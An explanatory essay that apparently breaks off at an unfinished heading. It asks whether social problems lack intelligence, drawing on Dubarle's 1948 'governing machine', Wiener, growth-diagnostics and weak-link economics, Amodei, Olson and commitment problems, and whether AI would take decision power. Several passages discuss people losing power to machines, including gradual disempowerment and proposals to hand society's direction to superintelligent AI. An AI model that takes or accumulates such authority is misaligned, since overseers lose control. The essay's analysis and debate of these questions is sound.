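# Is intelligence what social problems lack, and would machine reasoning move power from people to machines?

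## Two questions that are often argued as one

The idea that a reasoning machine might solve society's problems, and might come to rule society as a result, is about as old as the electronic computer. It combines two separate claims. The first is that hunger, war and bad government persist because nobody has been clever enough to end them. The second is that power would pass to machines once they could do the thinking. In public debate, people often treat an answer to one as an answer to the other.

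### The governing machine of 1948

Both claims appear in a review of Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* that Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar and theologian interested in logic, wrote for *Le Monde* of 28 December 1948. Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had coined the word "cybernetics" for a general science of control and communication in animals and machines. The book had come out only on 22 October, when almost no machine could yet be called a computer. Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, counts the review among the first reactions to the book in the general press.

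Dubarle starts with anti-aircraft equipment, which already predicted where a plane would fly next, and a machine that could play decent chess, which looked feasible. In the full French text, reprinted in Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021), he imagines a machine that does the same for an economy. It collects figures on production and markets, then works out what will most probably happen, given the average psychology of human beings and the measures open to a government at that moment. He then extends the idea to equipment covering every political decision, in a world of many states or under a single government. He suggests that such a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine, might one day make up for the obvious inadequacy of "the heads and the customary apparatus" of politics.

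In Dubarle's French, that phrase places the fault in both the heads and the apparatus, but Wiener later translated it so that only the brain was at fault. Better reasoning is the cure if politicians and officials cannot work out what to do. But if the trouble lies in the parliaments and ministries through which they act, a more intelligent decision-maker would still have to act through the same institutions.

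Dubarle used game theory, John von Neumann's mathematics of strategy, to explain how the machine would come to rule. He treated politics as a game with many players. A state equipped with the machine would be the shrewdest player in every part of the game and the only one able to coordinate all the partial decisions. Everyone else would have to choose between near-immediate ruin and cooperation with the state's plan. The state could force this choice through skill alone, without violence.

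Dubarle did not expect any of it soon. He saw the volume of information as a serious difficulty and the instability of prediction as a worse one, because people change the rules of the human game while they are playing it. His example was the Gallup poll, which had just failed to predict President Truman's election. He could see only two ways to make the game stable. Either most players understand too little of what is going on, and skilled players exploit them, or most players have enough good will to leave the decisions to one or a few leaders. He disliked where this led, to a world state that might need deliberate injustice to produce a merely statistical happiness. By September 1950 he had become less enthusiastic about the whole idea. According to Triclot, he told readers of the review *Esprit* that the means for scientific government had barely begun to exist and that there was time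 to think about it.

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) quoted the review at length but saw a different danger. His 1954 revision describes the governing machine as "far too crude and imperfect" to take control of humanity on its own. He feared that some people would use such machines to increase their control over the rest, or that political leaders would manage populations by techniques as narrow as if a machine had conceived them. He thought this had already started, since both sides in the Cold War were basing policy on game theory. He also wrote that the United States had plenty of "know-how" but too little "know-what", the ability to determine what our purposes are to be. His example was an engineer who bought an expensive player piano but had no particular interest in the music.

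His reassurance about the machines was only for the time being. He said their great weakness, the one that "saves us so far", was that they could not *yet* take into account the vast range of probability in human affairs. He was describing the hardware of the early 1950s. His worry about the people who own the machines does not depend on the hardware in the same way, and the problem may get worse as the machines improve.

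### What each question asks

The first question is whether social problems stay unsolved for lack of intelligence. One way to picture it is to imagine adding a very large amount of good reasoning while everyone's interests and institutions stay the same, and to ask how much hunger or misgovernment would go away. Someone who answers yes expects a great deal of it to go away, while someone who answers no expects that the people who would lose by a solution would still block it, or that the parties would still want different things, however well they all reasoned. Few people would give the same answer for every problem, so a general yes or no is a claim about most problems.

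The second question is whether general-purpose machine reasoning, meaning AI that can work through problems in almost any field rather than just one task, would change who decides. Decisions could pass from people to machines, so that the machine's choice prevails when the two disagree. They could also pass, as Wiener feared, from many people to the few who direct the machines, which would change who decides without putting machines in charge.

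Intelligence here means the ability to work out what is true and which actions would achieve a given aim. For example, a traveller who misses the last train uses intelligence to work out a route home from two bus timetables. Intelligence in this sense does not include the traveller's wish to get home or the money for the bus fare.

A social problem is a condition that many people want changed and that only collective action or new rules can change. Parents may all want slower traffic outside a school, but none of them can get it just by driving slowly. It takes a speed limit and somebody to enforce it. A leaking roof that the owner can mend is not a social problem, even if it makes the household miserable.

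Power is the ability to get the outcomes one wants, even when others resist. A landlord who raises the rent and collects it from a tenant who objects has power over that tenant, though the tenant may well reason better.

AI has advanced beyond both the machines Wiener wrote about and the chatbots of 2023. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) reports that during 2025, AI agents (programs that carry out many-step tasks by themselves) became able to automate software jobs lasting hours. *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) illustrates the progress by comparing the chatbots of 2024 with the proof in 2026 of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers that had gone unproved since 1859. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a new leading model, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*,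 a weekly survey of the field, reports them level on one broad index of ability and three points apart on another. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual work, would be a further step. Some people expect it in under three years, while others expect AI to remain for now a technological revolution on the scale of the industrial one, with plenty left for humans to do. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, and nobody loses a job or a subsidy when it turns out to be right. This leaves the first question, whether the same ability would get far with problems where people do lose something.

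### Why one answer does not settle the other

Teslo (2026) reports in *Handing over humanity* that a man who builds AI at one of the big laboratories told her that once superintelligence arrives, he "cannot see any other option" for humanity than to live under the rule of an AI, with luck a benevolent one, though he didn't prefer that outcome. He may be right, but he goes directly from how capable the machine is to who governs, without explaining why people would obey it or why they would have no choice.

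Dubarle did connect the two questions, since his machine makes resistance ruinous. But a state that can outplay every opponent can use that ability to impose a stupid or cruel plan, so skill at winning power need not include skill at feeding people. A machine could also solve a social problem without gaining power. If it worked out how to end hunger in some region at a bearable cost, ministers could adopt the plan, take the credit and stay in office, or they could ignore it. And a housing office might let a machine decide who gets a flat because it was cheaper than the clerks, even if it was no wiser.

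All four combinations of answers are therefore possible, and at least one writer comes close to each. The essayist Scott Alexander is closest to answering yes to both questions. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026), a critic of Alexander, reports his view that people faced with a superintelligence of godlike intelligence and benevolence should simply ask it to arrange the universe as it sees fit. Even on this account, the machine's authority depends on its benevolence as well as its intelligence.

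Andrew Hall, a political economist, also expects a lot from added intelligence but wants citizens to stay in charge of it. In *Building Political Superintelligence* he argues that AI could make voters and governments smarter and representatives more faithful, with people writing the rules the machines work under. He gives a qualified yes to the first question, because he thinks many political problems rest on conflicts of values that "no amount of intelligence can undo". He hopes to build continued human control, but does not predict that it will come about by itself.

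Other writers address one question and say little about the other. In *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues that intelligence is not what social problems lack, and that poor cities go without clean water for political and social reasons. He touches on who would decide only in passing, remarking that a superintelligent machine might understand such obstacles but would have no way of overcoming them. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi come closer to a direct no on whether power would move to machines. In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they deny that even artificial general intelligence, AI of roughly human level in all areas, promises a bureaucracy without humans.

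In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and his co-authors address only the second question. They argue that people could gradually lose power as machines replace them in the economy, culture and the state, whether or not the machines govern well.

| | People go on deciding | Decisions pass to machines |
|---|---|---|
| **A shortage of intelligence is a large part of the trouble** | Hall: AI could improve government, with citizens still in charge | Alexander: a benevolent superintelligence could govern better, and people should let it |
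| **The trouble lies mostly elsewhere** | Fukuyama: the obstacles are political and social (he says little about who would decide) | Kulveit and co-authors: power could drift to machines however well or badly they govern (they take no side on what politics lacks) |

The placements in the lower row are loose. The whole argument made by Kulveit and his co-authors would still hold if better reasoning could solve every social problem, so they belong to the right-hand column more than to either row. Fukuyama could just as easily move to the right-hand column, since one can believe that no machine will ever persuade a city's vested interests to accept new water pipes and still expect a machine to run the ministry responsible for laying them. Wiener would have stood near Fukuyama in 1950, with the warning that "people" in the left-hand column might mean very few people.

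The right-hand column also mixes a forecast with a recommendation. Alexander's claim, as Zhou reports it, is about what people *should* do if a certain kind of machine existed. Kulveit and his co-authors describe something that *could* happen without anybody recommending it. The distinction became part of a public quarrel in late November 2026, when the news site Axios reported that executives at rival companies were attacking a view it called common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the charge. Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), thought the Axios wording uncharitable, since anyone who has an AI write code already lets it make some decisions. "Handoverism" is the current name for the larger proposal to deliberately transfer the authority to direct society to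 AI. Mowshowitz opposes it, but he considers every alternative he has seen either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI. His view of what would probably follow if somebody did build it is similar to that of the laboratory employee whom Teslo met.

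## What it means for intelligence to be the binding constraint

Fukuyama's argument about clean water is compatible with poor cities needing better engineers. A city may be short of engineers, money, honest contractors and agreement about who pays, all at once. His claim is about which shortage matters most. Economists call the factor that matters most the binding constraint and define it by its shadow price, which is the gain from one more unit of that factor while the others stay the same. If three bakers spend half the morning waiting for a bakery's only oven, a fourth baker has a shadow price near zero and a second oven has a high one. It is called a "shadow" price because it exists whether or not the factor is for sale.

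By this definition, intelligence is the binding constraint on solving a social problem if one more unit of intelligence would do more good than one more unit of anything else.

### How economists look for the constraint

The best-known method for finding a binding constraint comes from development economics. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) ask why the standard package of market reforms had worked well in some poor countries and badly in others. They start from distortions, such as a tax or a risk of expropriation, that make an activity worth less to the people who do it than to society. A distortion's shadow price is the gain in welfare from reducing it slightly, leaving aside any effect on the other distortions. No government can list all its distortions or predict how they interact, so they advise starting with the one that has the highest shadow price, because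 side effects are then less likely to cancel the gain.

Economists looking for a binding constraint work down a tree of questions. They ask whether investment is low because projects earn little, because investors cannot keep what they earn, or because finance costs too much. They choose a branch by looking at prices, because they expect people to pay a lot for anything whose shortage is holding the economy back.

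Brazil and El Salvador both saved little and gave their workers little schooling, and both were growing slowly around 2000 despite large reforms. Brazil had the highest lending rates among 16 Latin American countries and had borrowed abroad up to its limit, so savings were scarce there. El Salvador had the lowest lending rates, and when its emigrants sent more money home, domestic saving fell by almost the same amount and investment hardly moved. Educated Brazilians earned about the highest returns to education in the region, while educated Salvadorans earned less than the regional average. Hausmann and colleagues concluded that more schooling in El Salvador would mainly have lowered the returns to education.

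Education is the nearest thing to intelligence in the study. It was similarly scarce in both countries, but its price was high in one and low in the other. So to show that expertise is the binding constraint, one has to show that a government or country would use more of it, as well as that it has too little.

The final diagnosis for El Salvador does not clearly favour either side. The country had lost its cotton industry, coffee was in crisis, and it lacked ideas for new things to produce at a profit. The economists attribute this apparent shortage of intelligence to imitation. Whoever discovers that a new crop is profitable will soon have neighbours growing it too, so few people bear the cost of finding out. Cheap reasoning might lower that cost, but it would not stop the copying.

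The binding constraint can also change. The Dominican Republic grew fast for a decade after modest reforms, largely by giving special arrangements to tourist resorts and export factories. Its banks then grew beyond what a weak regulator could supervise, and the crisis that followed turned bank losses worth more than 20 percent of national income into public debt. Poor institutions had been a tolerable problem while the economy was small, but fixing them mattered more as it grew.

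In *Constraints to growth*, Mercer-Blackman writes that the method seldom produced priorities at the Asian Development Bank and similar lenders, because almost any issue can be made to look like a major constraint in some context. *Diagnostics for industrialisation* (2022), an Oxford review of such methods, still recommends it, but alongside others that look further ahead.

Price is a less reliable sign of scarcity when a government is buying intelligence. A minister who would lose votes by following good advice will pay little for it, even if citizens would gain a great deal. If a ministry pays little for analysis, the country may already have enough, or the people who would have to buy it may not benefit from using it.

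### How far more intelligence goes when nothing else changes

Economists often describe how two factors combine with a constant-elasticity formula:

Y = [aI^r + (1 − a)X^r]^(1/r)

Here Y is the outcome, I is the amount of intelligence applied and X is everything else, such as money, materials, data and people's consent. The weight a sets how much intelligence counts, and r sets how easily one factor can replace the other. The usual measure of that ease is the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − r). A delivery firm can replace fuel with intelligence fairly easily by planning better routes. In a polio campaign, planning cannot make up for having no vaccine.

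Suppose a is 0.5, X is fixed at 1 and intelligence starts at 1, so Y starts at 1. The table shows Y after intelligence grows tenfold and a hundredfold.

| Elasticity of substitution | Y when I = 10 | Y when I = 100 | Highest possible Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and the formula reduces to 2I/(1 + I), which stays below 2 however large I gets. The first tenfold increase in intelligence achieves most of the possible gain. With an elasticity of 2, a hundredfold increase multiplies the outcome by 30. The two cases differ only in how well intelligence can substitute for everything else.

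Much of the dispute over what AI can do for society is about this elasticity, and people on both sides tend to talk as if it were the same everywhere. It is likely to be high for designing a molecule and low for getting two armies to disarm. The gain from more intelligence also depends on how much a country already has. With the elasticity still at 0.5, a country that starts with 0.1 units of intelligence has an outcome of 0.18, and a tenfold increase in intelligence raises that to 1, a more than fivefold gain. The same tenfold increase would less than double the outcome for a country starting at 1.

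The formula is weak here because intelligence has no natural unit. "Ten times as much" makes sense for hours of expert work, but its meaning is much less clear for a mind that has ideas no expert would ever have.

### Amodei on the marginal returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei applied this way of thinking to AI in general. He proposed asking about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much an outcome improves when a little more intelligence is applied and all else stays the same. He imagined millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each working at ten to a hundred times human speed. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asked what it could achieve in five to ten years.

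He rejects the view that such a country would transform the world within days, which he thinks ignores the time it takes to build things and run experiments. He also rejects the view that it would add very little because data and social factors limit progress. He grants that careful people have raised this possibility, but says he can think of hundreds of problems, some of them social, that a large group of very clever people would help solve faster.

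He lists five things that limit intelligence or have to accompany it. The first is the speed of the outside world, since cells take days to grow however clever the biologist is. The second is data, which may be missing. The third is chaos, because small errors in measuring some systems grow so quickly that even a huge increase in computing power lets us predict them only slightly further ahead. The fourth is constraints that come from people, including laws, habits and the behaviour of governments, which he thinks have held back nuclear power and even elevators. The fifth is the laws of physics.

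Amodei expects most of these limits to weaken with time. A clever enough researcher who lacks data can design an instrument to collect it, or find a way to learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals. Reformers might improve the clinical trial system, or persuade a new jurisdiction to run trials with less bureaucracy. He thinks these limits hold intelligence back heavily at first, but that it increasingly "routes around" all of them except physics.

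He is most confident about biology. He estimates that the field makes about one major discovery a year, usually a new technique for measuring or altering living things, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of its progress. He thinks more talent would make them come at least ten times as fast, partly because the same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. He also points out that successful projects often had little money and that many discoveries could have come earlier. Biologists knew in the 1980s of the bacterial system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes in general. He concludes that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He doubts that it could fit 100 years into one, because some experiments have to wait for the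 results of others.

These are reasonable signs to look for, but the sign about delay is less reliable outside science. When a discovery in biology comes 25 years late, probably nobody had seen it earlier, but a reform that comes 25 years late may have been proposed every year and voted down.

Amodei is less sure that AI can solve social problems than scientific ones. He thinks good decisions can do much to reduce poverty, and he points to the East Asian governments that achieved growth of around 10 percent a year by getting a few policies right. But he expects corruption and weak institutions to hinder progress, doubts that an AI could plan a whole economy, and does not think governments should hand it their economic policy. He guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits would reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years.

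He sees "no strong reason" to believe AI will favour democracy and peace in the way he thinks it will favour health, because it can help both sides of a conflict. If anything, he worries that it suits autocrats, because it improves propaganda and surveillance. His hopes here depend on democracies getting the strongest AI first and keeping their lead. If they do, he thinks AI might help dissidents organise, make courts more impartial and get people the public services they are entitled to, though he calls these ideas vague and possibly utopian.

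The contrast between biology and peace is partly about whose outcome Y stands for. Cancer biologists face no opponent doing research of its own, so whatever they gain, patients gain too. When two rival states both become better at strategy, each may get a high return on its own intelligence, in the sense that it would lose badly without it, while the two together are no safer and no closer to peace.

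### Weak links in the economy

Amodei's essay offers guesses, but growth economists have modeled the same idea and put numbers on it. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2018) builds on a 1967 observation by the economist William Baumol. Industries that improve fast, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy because their products become cheap, while slow-improving services take up a growing share of spending. Growth then depends on whatever is both essential and hard to improve, and being very good at everything else helps less each year.

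Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) explains the related idea of a weak link with the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made a rubber seal brittle. Once the seal failed, the quality of the other parts could not save the shuttle.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, made the weak-links idea measurable. In their model, a machine can fully replace a worker within a given task, but one task cannot easily replace another. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. They rely mainly on a large literature on how easily machines substitute for labour, where recent estimates run from about 0.3 to 0.7, and they argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower. They also point out that computers' share of American business income fell from about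 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent now, even though computing power grew enormously. One would expect this fall if computing cannot replace the things it works alongside.

They then ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of the economy and the elasticity is σ, output grows by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)). The ceilings in the table above use this formula with s = 1/2. Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2 percent at an elasticity of 0.5, and by less than 1 percent at 0.3. They calculate a gain of 18 percent if machines became infinitely productive at all the work people do with their minds, which they estimate is a third of the economy. At an elasticity of 0.5 that gain would be 50 percent, and at 0.75 output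 would more than triple.

So a modest change in one number can make the difference between a good decade and an economic revolution. The estimates behind 0.3 come from how businesses combine machines and workers, so they give little guidance on how far analysis can replace trust in a peace negotiation.

### Whether the constraint lasts

These calculations hold "everything else" (X) fixed, but intelligence can change it. In the worked example with an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling of 2 is twice X. If better reasoning helps people double X, by designing a cheaper vaccine factory or a court procedure that works, the ceiling rises to 4. The long-run effect of intelligence therefore depends on how fast it can increase the other factors, which we can't tell from today's bottlenecks.

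Jones and Tonetti agree with much of this. When they let automation produce new ideas, which lead to more automation, growth speeds up, but slowly. If AI continues the historical pattern, American growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would otherwise have been. If machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040 and the equations produce infinite income by about 2060. That happens only if machines eventually take over every task. If people always have to do 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually settles at the rate people improve at those tasks, which the model sets at half a percent a year.

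The historical half of their paper offers some support to each side. They estimate that if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 and only improved the machines they already had, the American economy would have lost 87 percent of its productivity growth since then. This suggests that most progress came from removing one bottleneck after another. But American growth stayed near 2 percent a year for a century and a half, even with the arrival of electricity, antibiotics and the computer, so bottlenecks were not removed quickly enough to speed it up. The 87 percent estimate is also shaky. The two economists had ChatGPT estimate which tasks industry had automated in each year, a step they call heroic, and halving the automation rate it reported removes nearly all of the advantage they find for machines over people.

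Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement between the two camps largely to how seriously each takes weak links. Some of the disagreement is about timing. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, gives the fastest of Jones's scenarios as 13 percent growth by 2040 but predicts at least 30 percent, expecting automation to come sooner than Jones will consider. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, accepts that growth would accelerate once the vast majority of weak links were gone, and says this is why the large gains will come late. He adds that the dangers may come early, because the weak links that make a system hard to improve also make it easy to break. Someone with an AI that is superhuman at software could attack the financial system long before anyone has automated the rest of the economy.

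The long-run reply is convincing for bottlenecks that nobody defends. In these models, a business hands a task to a machine as soon as the machine is cheaper. But a political bottleneck may be somebody's job, subsidy or veto, and that person can also use intelligence to defend it.

### Useless, not the scarcest, or less and less useful

People who say that intelligence will not solve a problem may mean that it is useless for that problem, that something else is scarcer, or that each addition of it helps less than the one before. These claims need different evidence, and a person can hold one and reject the others.

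The strongest claim is that more intelligence would be useless, which means its shadow price is zero. Amodei's closest example is particle physics, where theorists have plenty of ingenious ideas but too little data to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner, and even that would give intelligence some value. To prove that intelligence is useless against hunger or war, a sceptic would have to show that no better plan, argument or treaty could make any difference. Fukuyama and most other sceptics set out to prove much less than that.

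The claim that something else is scarcer is more modest, and it leaves room for large gains from intelligence. With an elasticity of 2, once intelligence has grown to 10, one more unit of everything else would raise the outcome by 0.9 and one more unit of intelligence by only 0.33, so intelligence is no longer the binding constraint. Yet raising intelligence alone to 100 still takes the outcome from 4.3 to 30. Fukuyama could therefore be right about what poor cities lack most while Amodei was right that AI would do them a great deal of good. With an elasticity of 0.5 they could not both be right, because any increase in intelligence beyond 10 would add less than a tenth to the outcome.

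A shadow price leaves out what an extra unit costs, which also matters. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work is falling at least fourfold a year, which would make it about a million times cheaper after ten years. Nobody expects the cost of honest administration to fall that fast. A government might sensibly buy more reasoning first, even if a unit of honest administration would do more good, because the same money would buy far more reasoning.

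Diminishing returns are the easiest of the three to establish, but they prove the least because they appear in every row of the table. With an elasticity of 2, raising intelligence from 1 to 2 adds 0.46 to the outcome and raising it from 100 to 101 adds 0.27, but the gain per unit never drops below 0.25. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same two steps add 0.33 and 0.0002, and the gains do run out.

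Amodei thinks AI will probably help to build still more capable AI, but that this will matter less than people imagine because of diminishing returns, as other factors limit what the extra ability achieves. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objected that he seems to assume, without argument, that AI will stay only somewhat smarter than the best humans for five to ten years. He can answer this objection with diminishing returns only if the elasticity is low, because with a high elasticity an AI far beyond the best humans would achieve far more than his forecast allows.

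A separate question about returns is how much capability a developer gets from more computing power. Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, treat it as open. If capability rises in proportion to computing power, it will grow exponentially. If each equal step in capability takes several times more computing power than the last, progress will be slow. The answer does not carry over to social problems. Models could improve enormously each year without helping a stalled land reform. Or progress at the frontier could stop, and hospitals could still benefit for years as existing models became cheap enough to use everywhere.

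## Why social problems stay unsolved: ignorance, interests, broken promises and disagreement

In January 2026 Fukuyama wrote about a talk in which an engineer from a leading AI company suggested that artificial general intelligence could soon provide clean drinking water to struggling cities in the developing world. Fukuyama answered that these cities already know what a good water system looks like, and he listed the people who stand in the way. Residents do not want to pay higher charges, unionised water authority workers do not want to lose their jobs to automation, and business owners do not want crews tearing up the streets. The finance minister has other priorities and cannot raise taxes. Many poor countries also have water mafias, armed groups that buy water where it is cheap, resell it at extortionate prices and use violence against anyone who interferes.

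### A known design and a missing plan

Fukuyama's argument can be set out in six steps:

1. Engineers know how to build a good municipal water system.
2. Many cities still do not have one.
3. So a lack of engineering knowledge is not what keeps them without it.
4. What keeps them without it is opposition from people who would lose by the change, or think they would.
5. More intelligence would not overcome that opposition.
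6. So intelligence is not the binding constraint.

The first three steps are sound for most cities. The argument depends most on the fifth, which has the least support. Fukuyama denies that a superintelligent machine could overcome these obstacles, then immediately says that we lack "an implementation plan to put it in place in city X". But people make plans by thinking. If a better plan would get the pipes laid, then some kind of intelligence was missing, even if it was not the kind that engineers have.

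Clever planning seems able to meet some of the objections. Residents who buy from a water mafia may already pay more per litre than the new system would charge. If so, they could use the savings to pay for their connection in instalments. Crews could dig up the shopping streets at night. The finance minister might find a lender who accepts future water charges as security. The mafia is harder to deal with, because a plan would probably involve the police, and if the police take the mafia's money, nobody is left to carry it out.

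This reply to Fukuyama can also go too far. If every failure counts as a failure to think of a clever enough plan, no city could be a counterexample to the claim that more intelligence would help, and the claim is empty. It is fairer to hold fixed what each party wants and can do to the others, and then ask whether there is a plan that enough of them would accept or be unable to stop. Better reasoning helps if such a plan exists and nobody has found it. If no such plan exists, somebody's interests or power has to change first.

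Economists have reason to expect that a plan usually exists. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people who can bargain freely will not leave a gain unused, whoever holds the legal rights at the start. Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas state the political version in their 2014 paper *The Political Coase Theorem*. If making and enforcing a deal cost nothing, the parties should agree on efficient policies however bargaining power is divided. For example, if clean water is worth more to a city than it costs, the winners could compensate every loser and still come out ahead. When a city goes without it for decades, something must be preventing the bargain.

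### When nobody knows what to do

The simplest explanation is that nobody has found a solution. Before 1922, a child with type 1 diabetes usually died within a year or two, and doctors could do little except delay death with a starvation diet. In January 1922, a team in Toronto injected a fourteen-year-old boy with an extract containing insulin. By the end of 1923, a drug company was selling insulin across North America. Everyone wanted a cure and no union or ministry was blocking one, so the discovery removed the main obstacle.

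Discoveries do not always spread so quickly. According to *Impact of campaign-style delivery of routine vaccines*, an evaluation of an Indian government programme, only 62 percent of Indian children had received a full course of basic vaccines in 2016, decades after doctors began using them. The vaccines already existed, so the other 38 percent missed a full course for reasons other than a lack of medical discoveries.

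Knowledge can also exist without reaching the person who decides. A mayor who has never heard of a cheap and effective policy can't choose it, even if a university library holds twenty studies of it. Someone could fix this kind of ignorance by finding the studies and explaining them to the mayor, without discovering anything new.

### Losers who organise and winners who do not

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a small group with a lot to lose often beats a large group with more to gain. Suppose a new water system would save a million residents 20 dollars a year each and cost 500 water sellers 10,000 dollars a year each. The city would gain 15 million dollars a year overall. But a resident who takes a week off work to campaign for the system loses more than 20 dollars in wages, and will get the water anyway if other people campaign. A seller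 who puts 1,000 dollars into a fund for bribing councillors is protecting 10,000 dollars a year, and 500 sellers can easily check which of them has paid.

The residents could buy the sellers out for 5 dollars a year each and keep the remaining 15. But somebody would have to collect the money from a million people, each of whom would prefer the others to pay. Olson thought that large groups seldom manage this without compulsion or a private reward for those who contribute. The usual compulsion is a tax, which requires a council that already wants the reform.

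The economist Randall Holcombe applies Coase's reasoning to the same inequality, arguing that "transaction costs separate the elite from the masses." Some people can easily bargain with one another over public policy, while high transaction costs keep everyone else from taking part.

Large groups do sometimes win. Voting takes little effort, and scattered voters have obtained free schools and public pensions in many countries. Olson's theory therefore describes a tendency, and it probably fits water tariffs better than pensions, because few people think about water tariffs when they vote.

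Making each person more intelligent does not remove this problem. The writer Dror Poleg uses traffic to illustrate why. If every car drove perfectly but still took the fastest route for its own passenger, one that cut through a side street might save three minutes and slow down a whole neighbourhood. A system that assigned routes and speeds to every car might clear the jams, but it would have to delay some passengers for the sake of the rest, and those passengers would have to accept it. Poleg concludes that AI may make intelligence abundant but that "the scarce resource is consensus".

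Traffic is a milder case than the water mafia, because the drivers who cause a jam are also stuck in it, and nearly all of them could gain from a fair system. One of Poleg's readers asked whether his point holds inside a company, where employees agreed to be coordinated when they joined. It holds less well there. A better scheduler can be useful in a warehouse immediately because the warehouse already has the authority to tell people where to go, while a city would first have to obtain the authority to assign routes to private cars.

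### Promises that nobody can enforce

Two parties who can easily meet and bargain may still fail to agree because one of them cannot credibly promise to keep the deal later. This is called a commitment problem. Daron Acemoglu's 2003 paper *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* centres on it. The water workers' union can serve as an example.

Suppose the old waterworks produces benefits worth 30 million dollars a year. The workers get 10 million of that, in wages above what they could earn elsewhere, and everyone else gets 20 million. An automated system would produce 50 million. The workers can block it by striking, so the council offers them a pension worth 15 million a year. If the council keeps its word, the workers gain 5 million a year and everyone else gains 15 million.

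But once the new system is running, a strike no longer stops the water, so a later council could cancel the pension and save 15 million dollars a year. The workers should accept the offer only if they think the pension has more than a two in three chance of surviving, because two thirds of 15 million is the 10 million they already have. If they put the chance at one half, the offer is worth 7.5 million to them and they strike. The city then misses out on 20 million a year in benefits that both sides wanted to share. Doubling the pension may not help, because it also doubles what a later council would save by cancelling it.

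The workers in this example refuse to sign because they have worked out what a future council will be tempted to do. Less far-sighted workers would have signed, so the refusal doesn't come from a lack of intelligence.

Two companies in the same position could sign a contract and rely on a court to enforce it. Acemoglu pointed out that political bargains often have no court above them, since the party making the promise may control the courts. Rulers who stay in power cannot make a binding promise not to use it later, and those who give it up in return for a pension have to trust their successors to pay. Acemoglu argued that conflict over power explains more of why governments choose bad policies than leaders' mistaken beliefs about what works.

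Galiani and his co-authors tested the mechanism in a laboratory, where players bargained with more or fewer opportunities to commit themselves. Groups did better with more opportunities, even when some players had more of them than others and when using them required redistributing political power. The experiment supports the idea that commitment affects how people bargain, but it doesn't measure how many real cities lack pipes because people there cannot commit themselves.

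The city could pay the workers in advance, put the money in an account that no council can touch, or give them shares in the new company. Choosing an arrangement that a suspicious union would believe in takes some intelligence, but the city also needs a willing lender or an honest trustee, or perhaps someday an AI mediator that both sides trust.

### Disagreement about what a solution would be

People who argue about who should pay for clean water at least agree that clean water is good. In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* (1973), Rittel and Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, argued that many public problems lack even that agreement. They called such problems "wicked", in contrast to "tame" problems such as solving an equation or finding a checkmate in five moves. A chess player knows the goal and can tell when it has been reached, but planners who set out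 to end poverty have to decide what poverty is. Those who trace it to a weak economy are in effect working on a different problem from those who trace it to bad schools. Planners also cannot experiment as freely as a chess player trying out moves, because a city cannot build a motorway to see how it works and then restore the old neighbourhood.

Rittel and Webber concluded that policies for social problems cannot be "meaningfully correct or false". They reasoned that a pluralistic society has no public good that everyone accepts and no objective definition of fairness.

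Their idea combines uncertainty about what a policy will do with disagreement about what is worth having. Better analysis can reduce the uncertainty, but people may still disagree even when they have a perfect forecast. Suppose that Fukuyama's finance minister can pay for either city water pipes or rural clinics, and everyone agrees that the pipes would prevent 10,000 cases of illness a year and the clinics would save 200 lives. The mayor may still want the pipes because he thinks first of the city, and the minister may want the clinics because she thinks the villagers have waited longer. There is no further fact for a clever adviser to discover.

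Rittel and Webber went too far when they wrote that the search for a scientific basis for social policy is bound to fail. People who disagree about the ideal society often agree on a narrower aim, such as vaccinating more children, and one policy can clearly serve that aim better than another. Their argument is strongest against the hope that a sufficiently intelligent planner could calculate the right policy without anyone having to choose between the mayor and the minister.

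### Telling Brazilian mayors what works

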